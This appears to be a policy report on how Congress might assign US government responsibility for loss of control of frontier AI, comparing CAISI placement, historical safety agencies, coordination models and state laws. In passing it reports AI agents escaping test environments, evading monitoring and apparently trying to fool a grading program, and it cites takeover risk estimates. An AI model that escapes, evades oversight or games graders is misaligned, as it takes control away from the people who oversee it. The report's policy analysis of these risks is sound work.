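The simplest answer to the department's lack of AI expertise would be to give it CAISI. Some House lawmakers have considered this, according to two people who told Transformer about talks within the Science Committee. They also discussed moving it to the State Department or the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. They worried that Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. They saw Energy's national security resources and its supercomputing agreement with AI companies as advantages, while State has expertise in diplomacy and Defense in military uses of AI.

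The supercomputing agreement would give CAISI more computing power but also a new conflict of interest, so the lawmakers' objection to the Commerce Department applies to the Energy Department too. The War Department seems a worse choice, because it buys AI for soldiers and has just received orders to make sure that no company can switch off a system they rely on. The State Department could help find a copy of a model on a foreign server, but it has no laboratories for testing models.

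A move could also make CAISI less useful. Its staff might have to wait for clearances, and developers might be less candid with a department that also designs weapons. Researchers who wanted to publish might leave, and in a team of about 30 a few departures would matter. Transformer reported that no move was likely soon. The White House has not shown much interest in having the department lead either. Its June order on frontier models does not name the department, though this is weak evidence because the order's tests concern hacking.

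Congress could get much of the benefit without moving anyone. It could pay for CAISI's staff to run autonomy tests on the laboratories' isolated machines and leave the nuclear tests to the NNSA. It could then change the Hawley-Blumenthal bill so that developers must share information with CAISI, giving the government's best AI testers a legal right to the code and weights they now see only by agreement. Someone other than CAISI would still need the power to act on the findings, because the bill does not give that power to the Energy Secretary or anyone else.

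## Would a new agency do better?

The Commerce Department promotes exports of American AI, and the Energy Department works with the companies that make it, so either might be lenient with a developer. A new agency could have safety as its only job. Congress has created several such bodies for dangerous technologies since 1945, and their history suggests how long an AI agency might take to create and how well it might work. But a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 removed much of the independence that made new agencies attractive.

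### Nuclear power

In August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might make possible a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb. The public learned of the danger six years later, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Within a year, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred control of the nuclear program from the Army to a commission of five civilians. The Atomic Energy Commission had powers far beyond anything in the AI bills. It owned the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it, and it controlled almost all information about nuclear weapons.

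In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission became responsible for both encouraging the industry and keeping it safe. Two years later it allowed a company to start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had said they lacked the information to be sure the site was safe. Some of that reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without hurting anyone. Congress did not split the commission until 1974. The oil crisis had made lawmakers want a separate body for energy research, and that probably contributed to the split as much as worries about safety did.

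Congress left the promotion of nuclear power to officials under the president. According to The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), Congress gave safety standards and licensing to a new independent body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because that work had gone badly when mixed with politics and industry pressure.

The split didn't immediately produce a good regulator. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the NRC, as then organized and staffed, could not keep plants acceptably safe. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with one administrator whom the president could dismiss, but Congress kept the five. No American power reactor has had a comparable accident since. Many critics now complain instead that the NRC's caution has made new reactors too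 slow and expensive to build, and in 2024 Congress told it to work more efficiently.

### Aviation

Engineers from government and industry proposed a modern air traffic control system in 1948, but Congress was slow to pay for it. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The pilots were flying in airspace where controllers did not keep planes apart. Two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed 61 people in the spring of 1958. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency that August, almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

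The new agency could write safety rules, certify aircraft and manage the airspace that civilian and military pilots shared. Congress moved much of this work to it from the Commerce Department. Flying has since become far safer, though much of the improvement came from jet engines, radar and better training. The agency's worst recent failure involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the agency had let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification.

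### Investigators who cannot punish

The National Transportation Safety Board finds out why planes, trains and ships crash. It opened in 1967 inside the Transportation Department, whose agencies it often had to criticize, and Congress made it independent in 1974. The board can subpoena evidence and publish what it finds, but it can't write a rule or fine anyone. Even so, by its own count, regulators and companies have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

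The Chemical Safety Board has similar powers and had a much worse start. Congress created it in November 1990, nearly six years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and a year after an explosion at a Texas plastics plant killed 23 workers. The board did not open until January 1998 because it had no money. Its reports are thorough, but regulators can ignore them. In 2006 the board asked the federal workplace safety agency for a rule on explosive dust, and in 2017 that agency dropped the idea. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the board.

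### Airport security

After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Scotland, a presidential commission warned in 1990 that aviation security was seriously flawed, but airlines kept hiring low-paid contractors to screen passengers. Ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), made screening a federal job and gave the agency the emergency powers it later used on pipelines.

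TSA had a year to hire more than 50,000 screeners. It met the deadline, but the cost of one recruitment contract rose from $104 million to more than $700 million. No one has hijacked an American airliner since, which may have more to do with locked cockpit doors than with screening. In 2015, undercover testers reportedly got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

### A danger that got no agency

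In July 1974, a group of biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers join genes from different organisms. The group feared that the experiments could create a new disease. After a conference at Asilomar in California, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety rules in June 1976 for the laboratories it funded. Members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy for a national commission, but Congress passed none. The feared epidemics did not occur, and NIH soon began relaxing its rules.

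This is the best historical argument against creating an AI agency. NIH, which already existed, acted within two years, and a permanent commission might have spent decades regulating a danger that turned out to be small. However, NIH paid for much of the research, so it could punish a careless laboratory by withdrawing its grants. That threat wouldn't work on frontier AI developers, which don't need federal grants.

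### What the pattern shows

| Body | Early warning | Last big event before the law | Law | Warning to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Einstein's letter, 1939 | Hiroshima, 1945 | 1946 | 7 years |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Advisers' doubts about the Detroit reactor, 1956 | Oil crisis, 1973 | 1974 | 18 years |
| Federal Aviation Agency | Engineers' proposal, 1948 | Collisions of 1956 and 1958 | 1958 | 10 years |
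| Chemical Safety Board | Bhopal, 1984 | Texas explosion, 1989 | 1990 | 6 years |
| TSA | Presidential commission, 1990 | September 11, 2001 | 2001 | 11 years |
| None (recombinant DNA) | Biologists' letter, 1974 | None | None | No law |

In these cases, Congress went years without acting on experts' warnings. It usually acted after many people had died, and it acted fastest after September 11, when it also wasted the most money. By this standard, Congress isn't yet slow on AI. Sam Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models when he spoke to senators in May 2023, about three and a half years ago.

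For anyone designing an AI agency, a more useful pattern is that the agencies that started quickly and cheaply took over existing staff. The NRC opened three months after its law passed because it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators, and the aviation agency absorbed the people already doing the work at the Commerce Department. The Chemical Safety Board had no existing staff to take over.

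Six selected cases can't prove a general rule. They are famous mainly because a disaster led to an agency, so disasters naturally come before agencies in the table. Congress has sometimes acted before a disaster. In 1984, when the private rocket industry had barely begun, it required companies to get federal licenses and put the existing Transportation Department in charge of licensing. The length of the delay also depends on which warning is counted. For TSA, the delay falls to under five years if measured from the 1997 report of a second presidential commission. Nobody knows how safe flying or nuclear power would have become under some other arrangement.

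### The proposals for AI

The clearest plan for a new AI regulator, and one of the oldest, is a one-page framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023. It proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The body could audit companies, and its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules. The framework did not single out loss of control, but a licensing body with auditors could have added it. By 2025 the two senators had settled for their evaluation program at the Energy Department.

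Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on July 21, 2026, the same day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment but leave the reporting of safety incidents voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Under a voluntary system, OpenAI would not have had to report any of its earlier alarms.

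On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board. Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, so the result doesn't show how many senators support the bill. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

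A safety board would be worth having if it could compel evidence from developers, as the National Transportation Safety Board can from airlines. With that power, it could have investigated the Hugging Face breach without depending on OpenAI for access or permission to publish. Another body would still have to be responsible for stopping dangerous tests.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, often called the kill switch bill, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The bill would not create an agency. The company would hold the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced by two House members in July, according to The Framework (2026). Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill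 on September 16, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the bill the latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation.

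Paul's objection is fair against a broad mandate, though Congress could meet it by limiting the bill to frontier models. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI could already stop its agents in June and July but did not do so in time. The bill would also miss research prototypes and copies on other people's computers.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose the largest new body, a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create the department and permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits (*Reason*, November 2026, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*).

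A secretary of AI would have direct access to the president, a large budget and no duty to help the industry grow. A ban also gives officials less room to do favors than a licensing system does. But the department would have to decide which systems have the forbidden traits, and the title of Reason's article suggests that critics think the definitions already cover products in use today. Enforcing a pause on a whole industry from the department's first day would also take far more staff than inspecting only the largest developers.

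### What the Supreme Court did to independence

Many people want a new agency because they want one that a president can't order to ignore a danger. For about ninety years, Congress could provide this independence by creating a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

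The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse her of wrongdoing. The justices held, six to three, that he could do this. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself or sues them in federal court, and that anyone who uses the president's power must answer to him.

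An agency that could order an AI developer to halt a test would almost certainly be using executive power too. If its head blocked a model that the White House wanted released, the president could fire them the same day and choose a more agreeable replacement, subject to the rules on acting officials and Senate confirmation. A fixed term would not prevent this, so it would protect any of the proposed regulators, including an under secretary at Commerce, less than it appears to.

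The decision leaves two possible exceptions, and the first would not help an AI agency. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court let a Federal Reserve governor keep her protection from removal. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says this rested on the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which the justices trace to the national banks of the early republic. An AI agency could not claim such a history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow because it was based on the governor's right to argue her case before losing her job.

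The other exception is more promising. Roberts wrote that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely help Congress legislate, and that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. So Congress could probably create an independent investigator of AI incidents that reported to it, much as the Government Accountability Office does. The investigator could examine a breach and publish the results without the president's approval. It might not be able to sue a company that refused to hand over its logs, because the Court treats the decision to seek a court order as executive power. A congressional committee might have to issue the subpoena instead.

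The ruling has a respectable argument behind it. Roberts wrote that voters should know whom to blame when officials use power badly, and that they can't if the president has no control over those officials. This applies to loss of control because one of the five tests of responsibility is that an identifiable person answers for failures. If an independent commission ignored an alarm and a model escaped, the president could blame commissioners he had no power to remove. The experts who studied Three Mile Island wanted a single, removable administrator for similar reasons.

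The three dissenting justices worried about the loss of expert judgment. Justice Sotomayor wrote that "chaos will follow", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the same article, the law professor Gillian Metzger calls some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and says she thinks the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If courts agree, a president might be able to dismiss an inspector over an unwelcome finding about an AI company, though the Court has not decided this.

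Trump fired an NRC commissioner in 2025, before the Court had ruled. Representative Frank Pallone objected that Congress had insulated the commission from "the whims of any president" to protect the public, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The Regulatory Review argues that accidents are now more likely unless others compensate, such as courts, Congress, the industry and its insurers. Reactor operators must carry private insurance, so a careless one may have to pay higher premiums. No federal law makes AI developers insure against an escaped model, so a new AI agency would have less support if a president pressed it to ignore risks.

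### What Congress can still do

Congress can still make a new agency harder for one person to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote. On a commission split between the parties, a supermajority would need at least one vote from the minority. The Service warns that such rules could slow the agency or prevent it from acting.

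Empty seats are a serious problem for a commission that must issue emergency orders. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that presidents can now remove the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty. If a stop order needed three votes and only two commissioners remained, the commission could not issue one. Congress could avoid this by letting one official issue a short-term order and requiring several votes to lift it early. Companies would still need quick access to a judge in case too few commissioners remained to lift a mistaken order.

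Firm statutory duties are probably better protection than voting rules. A president can replace an agency's head but can't repeal the statute, and under *Loper Bright* judges would decide what it required. If a law required the agency to stop a test whenever an agent took over a computer without permission, a new head who refused would be breaking the law. A court could then order the agency to act, if Congress had given someone, such as a state or an affected company, the right to sue. A lawsuit would be too slow for an emergency, but the threat of one might discourage a president from replacing the head.

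### Is a new agency worth the wait?

Independence is now a much weaker reason to create a new agency, so the best remaining reason is focus. The agency's head would not be responsible for exports or scientific projects, so could not trade safety for them, and Congress could judge the agency by one result. It would also give people who study misaligned models a place to build a career, which matters when experienced inspectors are scarce. Congress could, however, write the same duty, right of entry and stop order into a law for Commerce, so the powers do not require a new agency.

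A new agency would cost more than an office inside a department, but the difference is small by federal standards. It would need its own personnel office, inspector general and secure building. If these raised the earlier estimate of 137 staff by a quarter, the extra 34 people would cost about $10 million a year.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, would be a bigger problem. An agency that dealt with only about six developers would hear mostly from them and might hire from them, and its staff might hope to work for them later. The Federal Aviation Administration's trust in Boeing shows that separation from the Commerce Department does not prevent this. A regulator whose only job is preventing accidents also has a reason to be too cautious, because it gets blamed for every accident but rarely for delaying something useful. This may explain some of the Nuclear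 Regulatory Commission's caution. An AI agency might become too friendly to developers or too slow to approve anything, and it is hard to predict which is more likely.

The strongest objection to a new agency is the time it would take to set up. If it had to start with no staff, developers might release several generations of models before its first inspector started work. Moving CAISI's small staff into the agency would help, if they were willing to go. The Senate would also have to confirm the agency's leaders.

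Congress could get most of the focus of a new agency without waiting for one to be set up. It could start the work inside Commerce, in an office with its own budget and no role in promoting AI, and separate the office later. Nuclear regulation developed in roughly this way, and the staff carried on with their jobs when the NRC opened. But Congress took 20 years to make that split, and in the meantime the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. An AI law could avoid a similar delay by setting a date, perhaps four years after it passed, when the office would automatically leave Commerce unless Congress voted to keep it there.

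## One lead agency or several that coordinate?

An AI office that starts inside Commerce and leaves later would still need the FBI, CISA and the Energy Department's weapons scientists. Congress therefore has to decide how agencies should share the work, as well as where to put the main office. It could use one of three models:

- Lead: one agency is answerable for loss of control. It does most of the testing, inspecting and stopping itself, and directs other agencies when it needs them.
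- Distributed: each agency handles the part of the risk that falls in its own field, and a coordinator such as the SI Force tries to keep them consistent. Nobody is answerable for the whole.
- Hybrid: one agency is answerable for the whole risk and makes the final decisions, but other agencies keep their specialties and must give it their findings.

Whether agencies' responsibilities overlap is a separate question from whether the agencies coordinate. Camacho and Glicksman (2020) argue in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* that confusing overlap with coordination had bad effects when Congress reorganized bank supervision.

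### What shared responsibility does well and badly

The federal government commonly divides a job among several agencies. The average law gives powers to almost three agencies, according to an estimate cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012) note in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that 15 federal agencies have a part in food safety. Congress sometimes divides a job because it wants several kinds of expertise. But congressional committees also compete to win powers for the agencies they oversee, and some overlaps build up by accident as Congress passes more laws.

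When agencies' responsibilities overlap, one can catch a problem that another misses. Freeman and Rossi point out that if the agency that regulates offshore drilling neglects safety, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig might still find the problem. For AI, suppose two offices each have a 30% chance of missing a serious alarm. If they check independently, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If both rely on the same report from the developer, the chance stays close to 30%, so a second office adds much more protection if it has its own access to the logs.

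Several agencies may also be harder for an industry to capture than one, because lobbyists have to win over each of them. This protection is probably weaker for frontier AI, since a handful of very rich companies could easily afford to lobby every agency.

The main drawback of having several agencies coordinate is that each may leave a problem to the others. Federal water policy involves dam operators, wildlife officials and pollution regulators, and none of them is responsible for the whole system. Before the 2008 financial crisis, five federal agencies each supervised their own part of the financial sector, and critics said nobody dealt with risks to the system as a whole.

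Congress responded in 2010 with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mostly of existing regulators. Unlike the SI Force, the council has a statutory duty to watch for systemic risk, and it can place a large financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. It did this to four nonbank companies. A court overturned the decision on MetLife, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other three. So a council can be responsible for a risk if Congress gives it a duty and the power to act, but its members may lose interest in using that power.

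Merging every agency involved would not be a good answer either. When Congress created Homeland Security after September 11, it combined parts of more than 40 agencies, and Freeman and Rossi found that many disputes moved inside the new department. An AI agency that absorbed the government's nuclear, biological and cyber experts would probably have the same problem.

### Biotechnology: three agencies and a grass that escaped

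Biotechnology is a useful test of the distributed model because Congress never chose a single regulator for it. In June 1986 the Reagan White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws. It assigned food and drugs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), plants that might act as pests to the Agriculture Department, and pesticides and many engineered microbes to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If a product needed more than one review, one agency would lead.

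The framework let experts who already understood crops and drugs start work at once, and companies got an answer without waiting for a new law. Scientists have found no evidence that the engineered foods now on sale are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones.

The gaps appeared where a product passed from one agency's area of responsibility to another's. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a corn that makes its own insecticide, for animal feed but not for people, because it could not rule out allergic reactions. Two years later, campaigners paid for tests and found StarLink in taco shells. The EPA had set the restriction, but no agency was routinely checking food for the corn. Companies recalled about 300 products, though federal health officials did not find that the corn had caused any allergic reactions.

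In a second case, which is closer to a runaway AI, an agency dealt with an escape only while it fell within the agency's mission. In 2003, a lawn grass that Scotts had engineered to survive weedkiller escaped from test fields in Oregon. The Agriculture Department fined the company $500,000 in 2007, but people could not get rid of the grass. It was still growing wild in 2017, when the department stopped regulating it after concluding that it was unlikely to be a plant pest, the legal test the department had to apply.

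Some products did not fit the existing rules at all. In 2011 the department decided it had no authority over another Scotts grass because the company had made it without genetic material from plant pests. The National Academies warned in *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) that the agencies' powers might not cover some future products.

### Cybersecurity: a coordinator for agencies that already had jobs

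In cybersecurity, Congress kept the existing agencies and added a coordinator, the National Cyber Director, through a defense law in January 2021. The director advises the president, leads work on a national strategy and reviews agencies' cyber budgets, but cannot order an agency to carry out an operation. The first director took office in July 2021, and the office did not get its own funding until that November.

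The office has produced useful work, including a national strategy in 2023 and a published plan that named the agency responsible for each task. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that the strategy lacked measures of results and full cost estimates. Coordination has not made the rules simple, either. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies.

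A coordinator is most useful for bringing people together. In a May 2026 letter published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), members of Congress asked the director to gather agencies and companies to plan for the large number of software flaws that AI was finding. The request was sensible because CISA, the NSA and the software companies already had jobs that the director could coordinate.

Loss of control is different because no agency is responsible for it. If a director asked every agency for its plan to stop a misaligned model, each could truthfully reply that this wasn't its responsibility. Coordination could still help once an agent had escaped, since the FBI and CISA have roles in the response, but it would do little to find the problem before then.

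### How the models would handle AI incidents

The table assumes that in the lead-agency and hybrid models Congress has given the main agency the power to inspect developers and stop a test.

| Event | Lead | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm like the one at OpenAI on June 27 | The agency can stop the test | Nobody has to act | The lead agency can stop the test |
| A copy of a model on foreign servers | The agency directs the search, but needs its own foreign contacts | The FBI has contacts, but nobody has to direct the search | The lead agency directs the search and uses the FBI's contacts |
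| A model that may help build a nuclear weapon | The agency needs its own weapons experts | The Energy Department tests it | The Energy Department tests it and reports to the lead agency |
| The main agency misses a warning | Probably nobody else notices | There is no main agency | A specialist agency may notice |

The hybrid does best here, but it would work only if Congress wrote the other agencies' duties carefully. Freeman and Rossi distinguish laws that let one agency consult another from laws that require it. Permission adds little, since agencies can usually consult each other anyway, but a requirement can be powerful. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult wildlife officials before major projects, and they rarely ignore the advice, because they could face penalties or lose in court if they did. Congress could similarly require the Energy Department to consult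 the lead AI agency before letting AI agents design weapons components.

Requiring several agencies to agree is riskier, because any one of them can block a decision. Such a requirement may be reasonable before the government permits something dangerous, but it would be a bad rule for an emergency stop order. The lead agency should be able to issue the order alone and consult the others afterwards.

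Coordination required by statute may also "muddy lines of executive accountability" (Shah 2018, *Congress's Agency Coordination*). If the lead agency missed an AI system's escape, its head could blame the NSA for reporting late. Deadlines for sharing findings would make that excuse easier to check.

### The Cantwell-Rounds letters

Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds asked the White House on October 13, 2026, to organize the whole government around AI safety. They wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs the SI Force, and Michael Kratsios. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they said companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things.

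The senators wanted CAISI to lead on safety standards, including protections against agents escaping or exceeding their permissions. CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories would test models, with help from universities and private evaluators. The tests would cover ways of escaping and "other autonomous rule-breaking behavior", as well as weapons and hacking, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). The NSA, DARPA and the National Science Foundation could help with standards for defensive AI tools.

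This is close to the hybrid model, and it includes loss of control among the risks to test for. But a letter cannot give CAISI the right to demand a model. The outside testers face the same limit. Johnson reports that METR's president told Congress in September that nondisclosure agreements restrict what his researchers can say about parts of their work.

On November 17 the two senators wrote to Clayton again, mostly about cyber defense (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They reported that major banks had found unauthorized AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes could not tell whether the customer had sent them. They said there was no "coordinated national strategy" and asked for a plan that would "assign agency responsibilities" and specify the powers and money needed.

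About a week later, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" to modernize federal systems. Better defenses would hinder an escaped AI agent, but they would not establish who must stop a developer from running it.

### Where the states fit

The states already share responsibility for overseeing frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that give developers there legal duties no federal statute imposes.

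California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. Developers usually have 15 days to report, but if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The law does not separately define "loss of control", but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The thresholds are 50 people or $1 billion, the same ones the House bills later used. A loss of control normally has to injure or kill someone before it counts as a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour deadline helps less than it seems to.

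The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted only under the law's category for models that deceive their developer, and OpenAI could have argued that its agents were just trying to fool a grading program.

Another provision, which may be more useful for spotting trouble early, requires large developers to send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

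Few people will see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the governor and legislators may get redacted versions. Starting in 2027, the emergency office will publish summaries of incidents. State officials may pass reports to the federal government but do not have to, according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack, so California could receive a warning that never reaches CAISI.

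New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois followed in July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as modeled on California's and New York's and aimed at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (ABC7 Chicago, 2026) reports that it also requires yearly independent audits, which California's law does not.

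These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls disclosure the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. None of the three states has set up an office that could inspect a developer's agents every day and halt a test.

### One national rule or a national minimum?

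Supporters of a single rule want Congress to override state laws on frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state could in effect set policy for everyone. Fifty state offices would also compete for the few people who can judge whether an agent is dangerous, and none of them could see classified intelligence or negotiate with a foreign government over an escaped copy of a model.

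Supporters of state laws want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. The coalition letter published by ARI warns Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". States have also acted when Congress did not. On signing the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

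The *Slaughter* decision strengthens the case for keeping state laws, because the president can now dismiss the head of almost any federal regulator but not a state attorney general. If a White House told the lead agency to ignore a warning, state officials might be the only ones with both a legal duty to act and the freedom to do so. President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws by executive order, but Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) found in April that agencies had missed several of the order's deadlines.

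The argument for a single rule is strongest for reporting, because different forms and deadlines waste time in an emergency. But Congress could fix that without overriding other state laws. According to *AISN #63*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, California's emergency office may defer to federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. Congress could require one report to the lead agency within a day of a serious escape, and require the agency to send it to the affected states immediately, so that state officials would have their own copy if the agency took no further action.

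## Should the duty be assigned before the danger is proven?

Whether Congress chose one agency or several, it would be assigning a duty to prevent something that is not known to have happened, which is an AI system escaping in a way that people could not reverse. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks takes a long time to collect and assess, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act early, they may lock in rules that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may get it too late.

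A government could also wait for years without learning much, because AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and often keep it private.

### The case for acting now

The argument for assigning the duty now runs roughly like this:

1. Within a few years, people could lose control of an AI system and be unable to regain it.
2. An office that could prevent this would take years to become good at its job.
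3. AI is improving so fast that clear proof of the danger might arrive only shortly before a disaster, or with it.
4. An unnecessary office would do far less damage than an uncontrolled AI system, and Congress could close it.
5. Therefore, Congress should assign the duty before anyone has proved the danger.

Paul Christiano, who used to head AI safety at CAISI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the most prominent recent warning of this kind. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in charge and anyone who wants to stop them would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the U.S. military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

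In an interview with Patel a week later, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

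These are one expert's judgments, and he was not speaking for the OpenAI board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and he admits that few people share this view. But he also told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to detect when things start going wrong, and an agency with assigned responsibility could help with that.

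If Christiano is right about the next 12 months, however, an agency founded in January would still be hiring when the danger arrived. His one-year estimate is a better argument for giving emergency powers to current officials than for creating a new agency.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also wants governments to act now. He told the UN Security Council in September that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute MIRI, goes further and argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Someone who believes this should think an office of 137 people is far too small.

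The weakest step in the argument is the claim that Congress could simply close an unnecessary office. Agencies acquire staff, allies and habits, and the companies they regulate may come to like rules that keep out competitors. The damage from a bad rule could also be hard to see, since nobody would know which useful product it had delayed.

### The case for waiting

The opposing argument accepts that AI could be dangerous but doubts that lawmakers know enough to help:

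1. Nobody knows how a severe loss of control would happen, so Congress cannot tell which powers would prevent it.
2. Rules written without that knowledge would probably aim at the wrong thing and be hard to remove.
3. An office that oversees a handful of rich companies might end up serving them.
4. Slowing AI would delay medical and scientific progress and could help China catch up.
5. Therefore, Congress should wait until people understand the danger better.

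Training thresholds, such as the 10²⁶ operations in several of the bills, are an example of how a rule can become outdated. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

House Speaker Johnson and President Trump have resisted new rules, but others have given more detailed reasons for doubting the danger. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that their unreliability protects against a sudden takeover for now. He expects that gap to close, so his argument supports waiting only for a while.

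The most careful skeptics of a sudden takeover do not argue for delay. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They want "a broad portfolio of defenses" and consider society's resilience the most neglected part of it.

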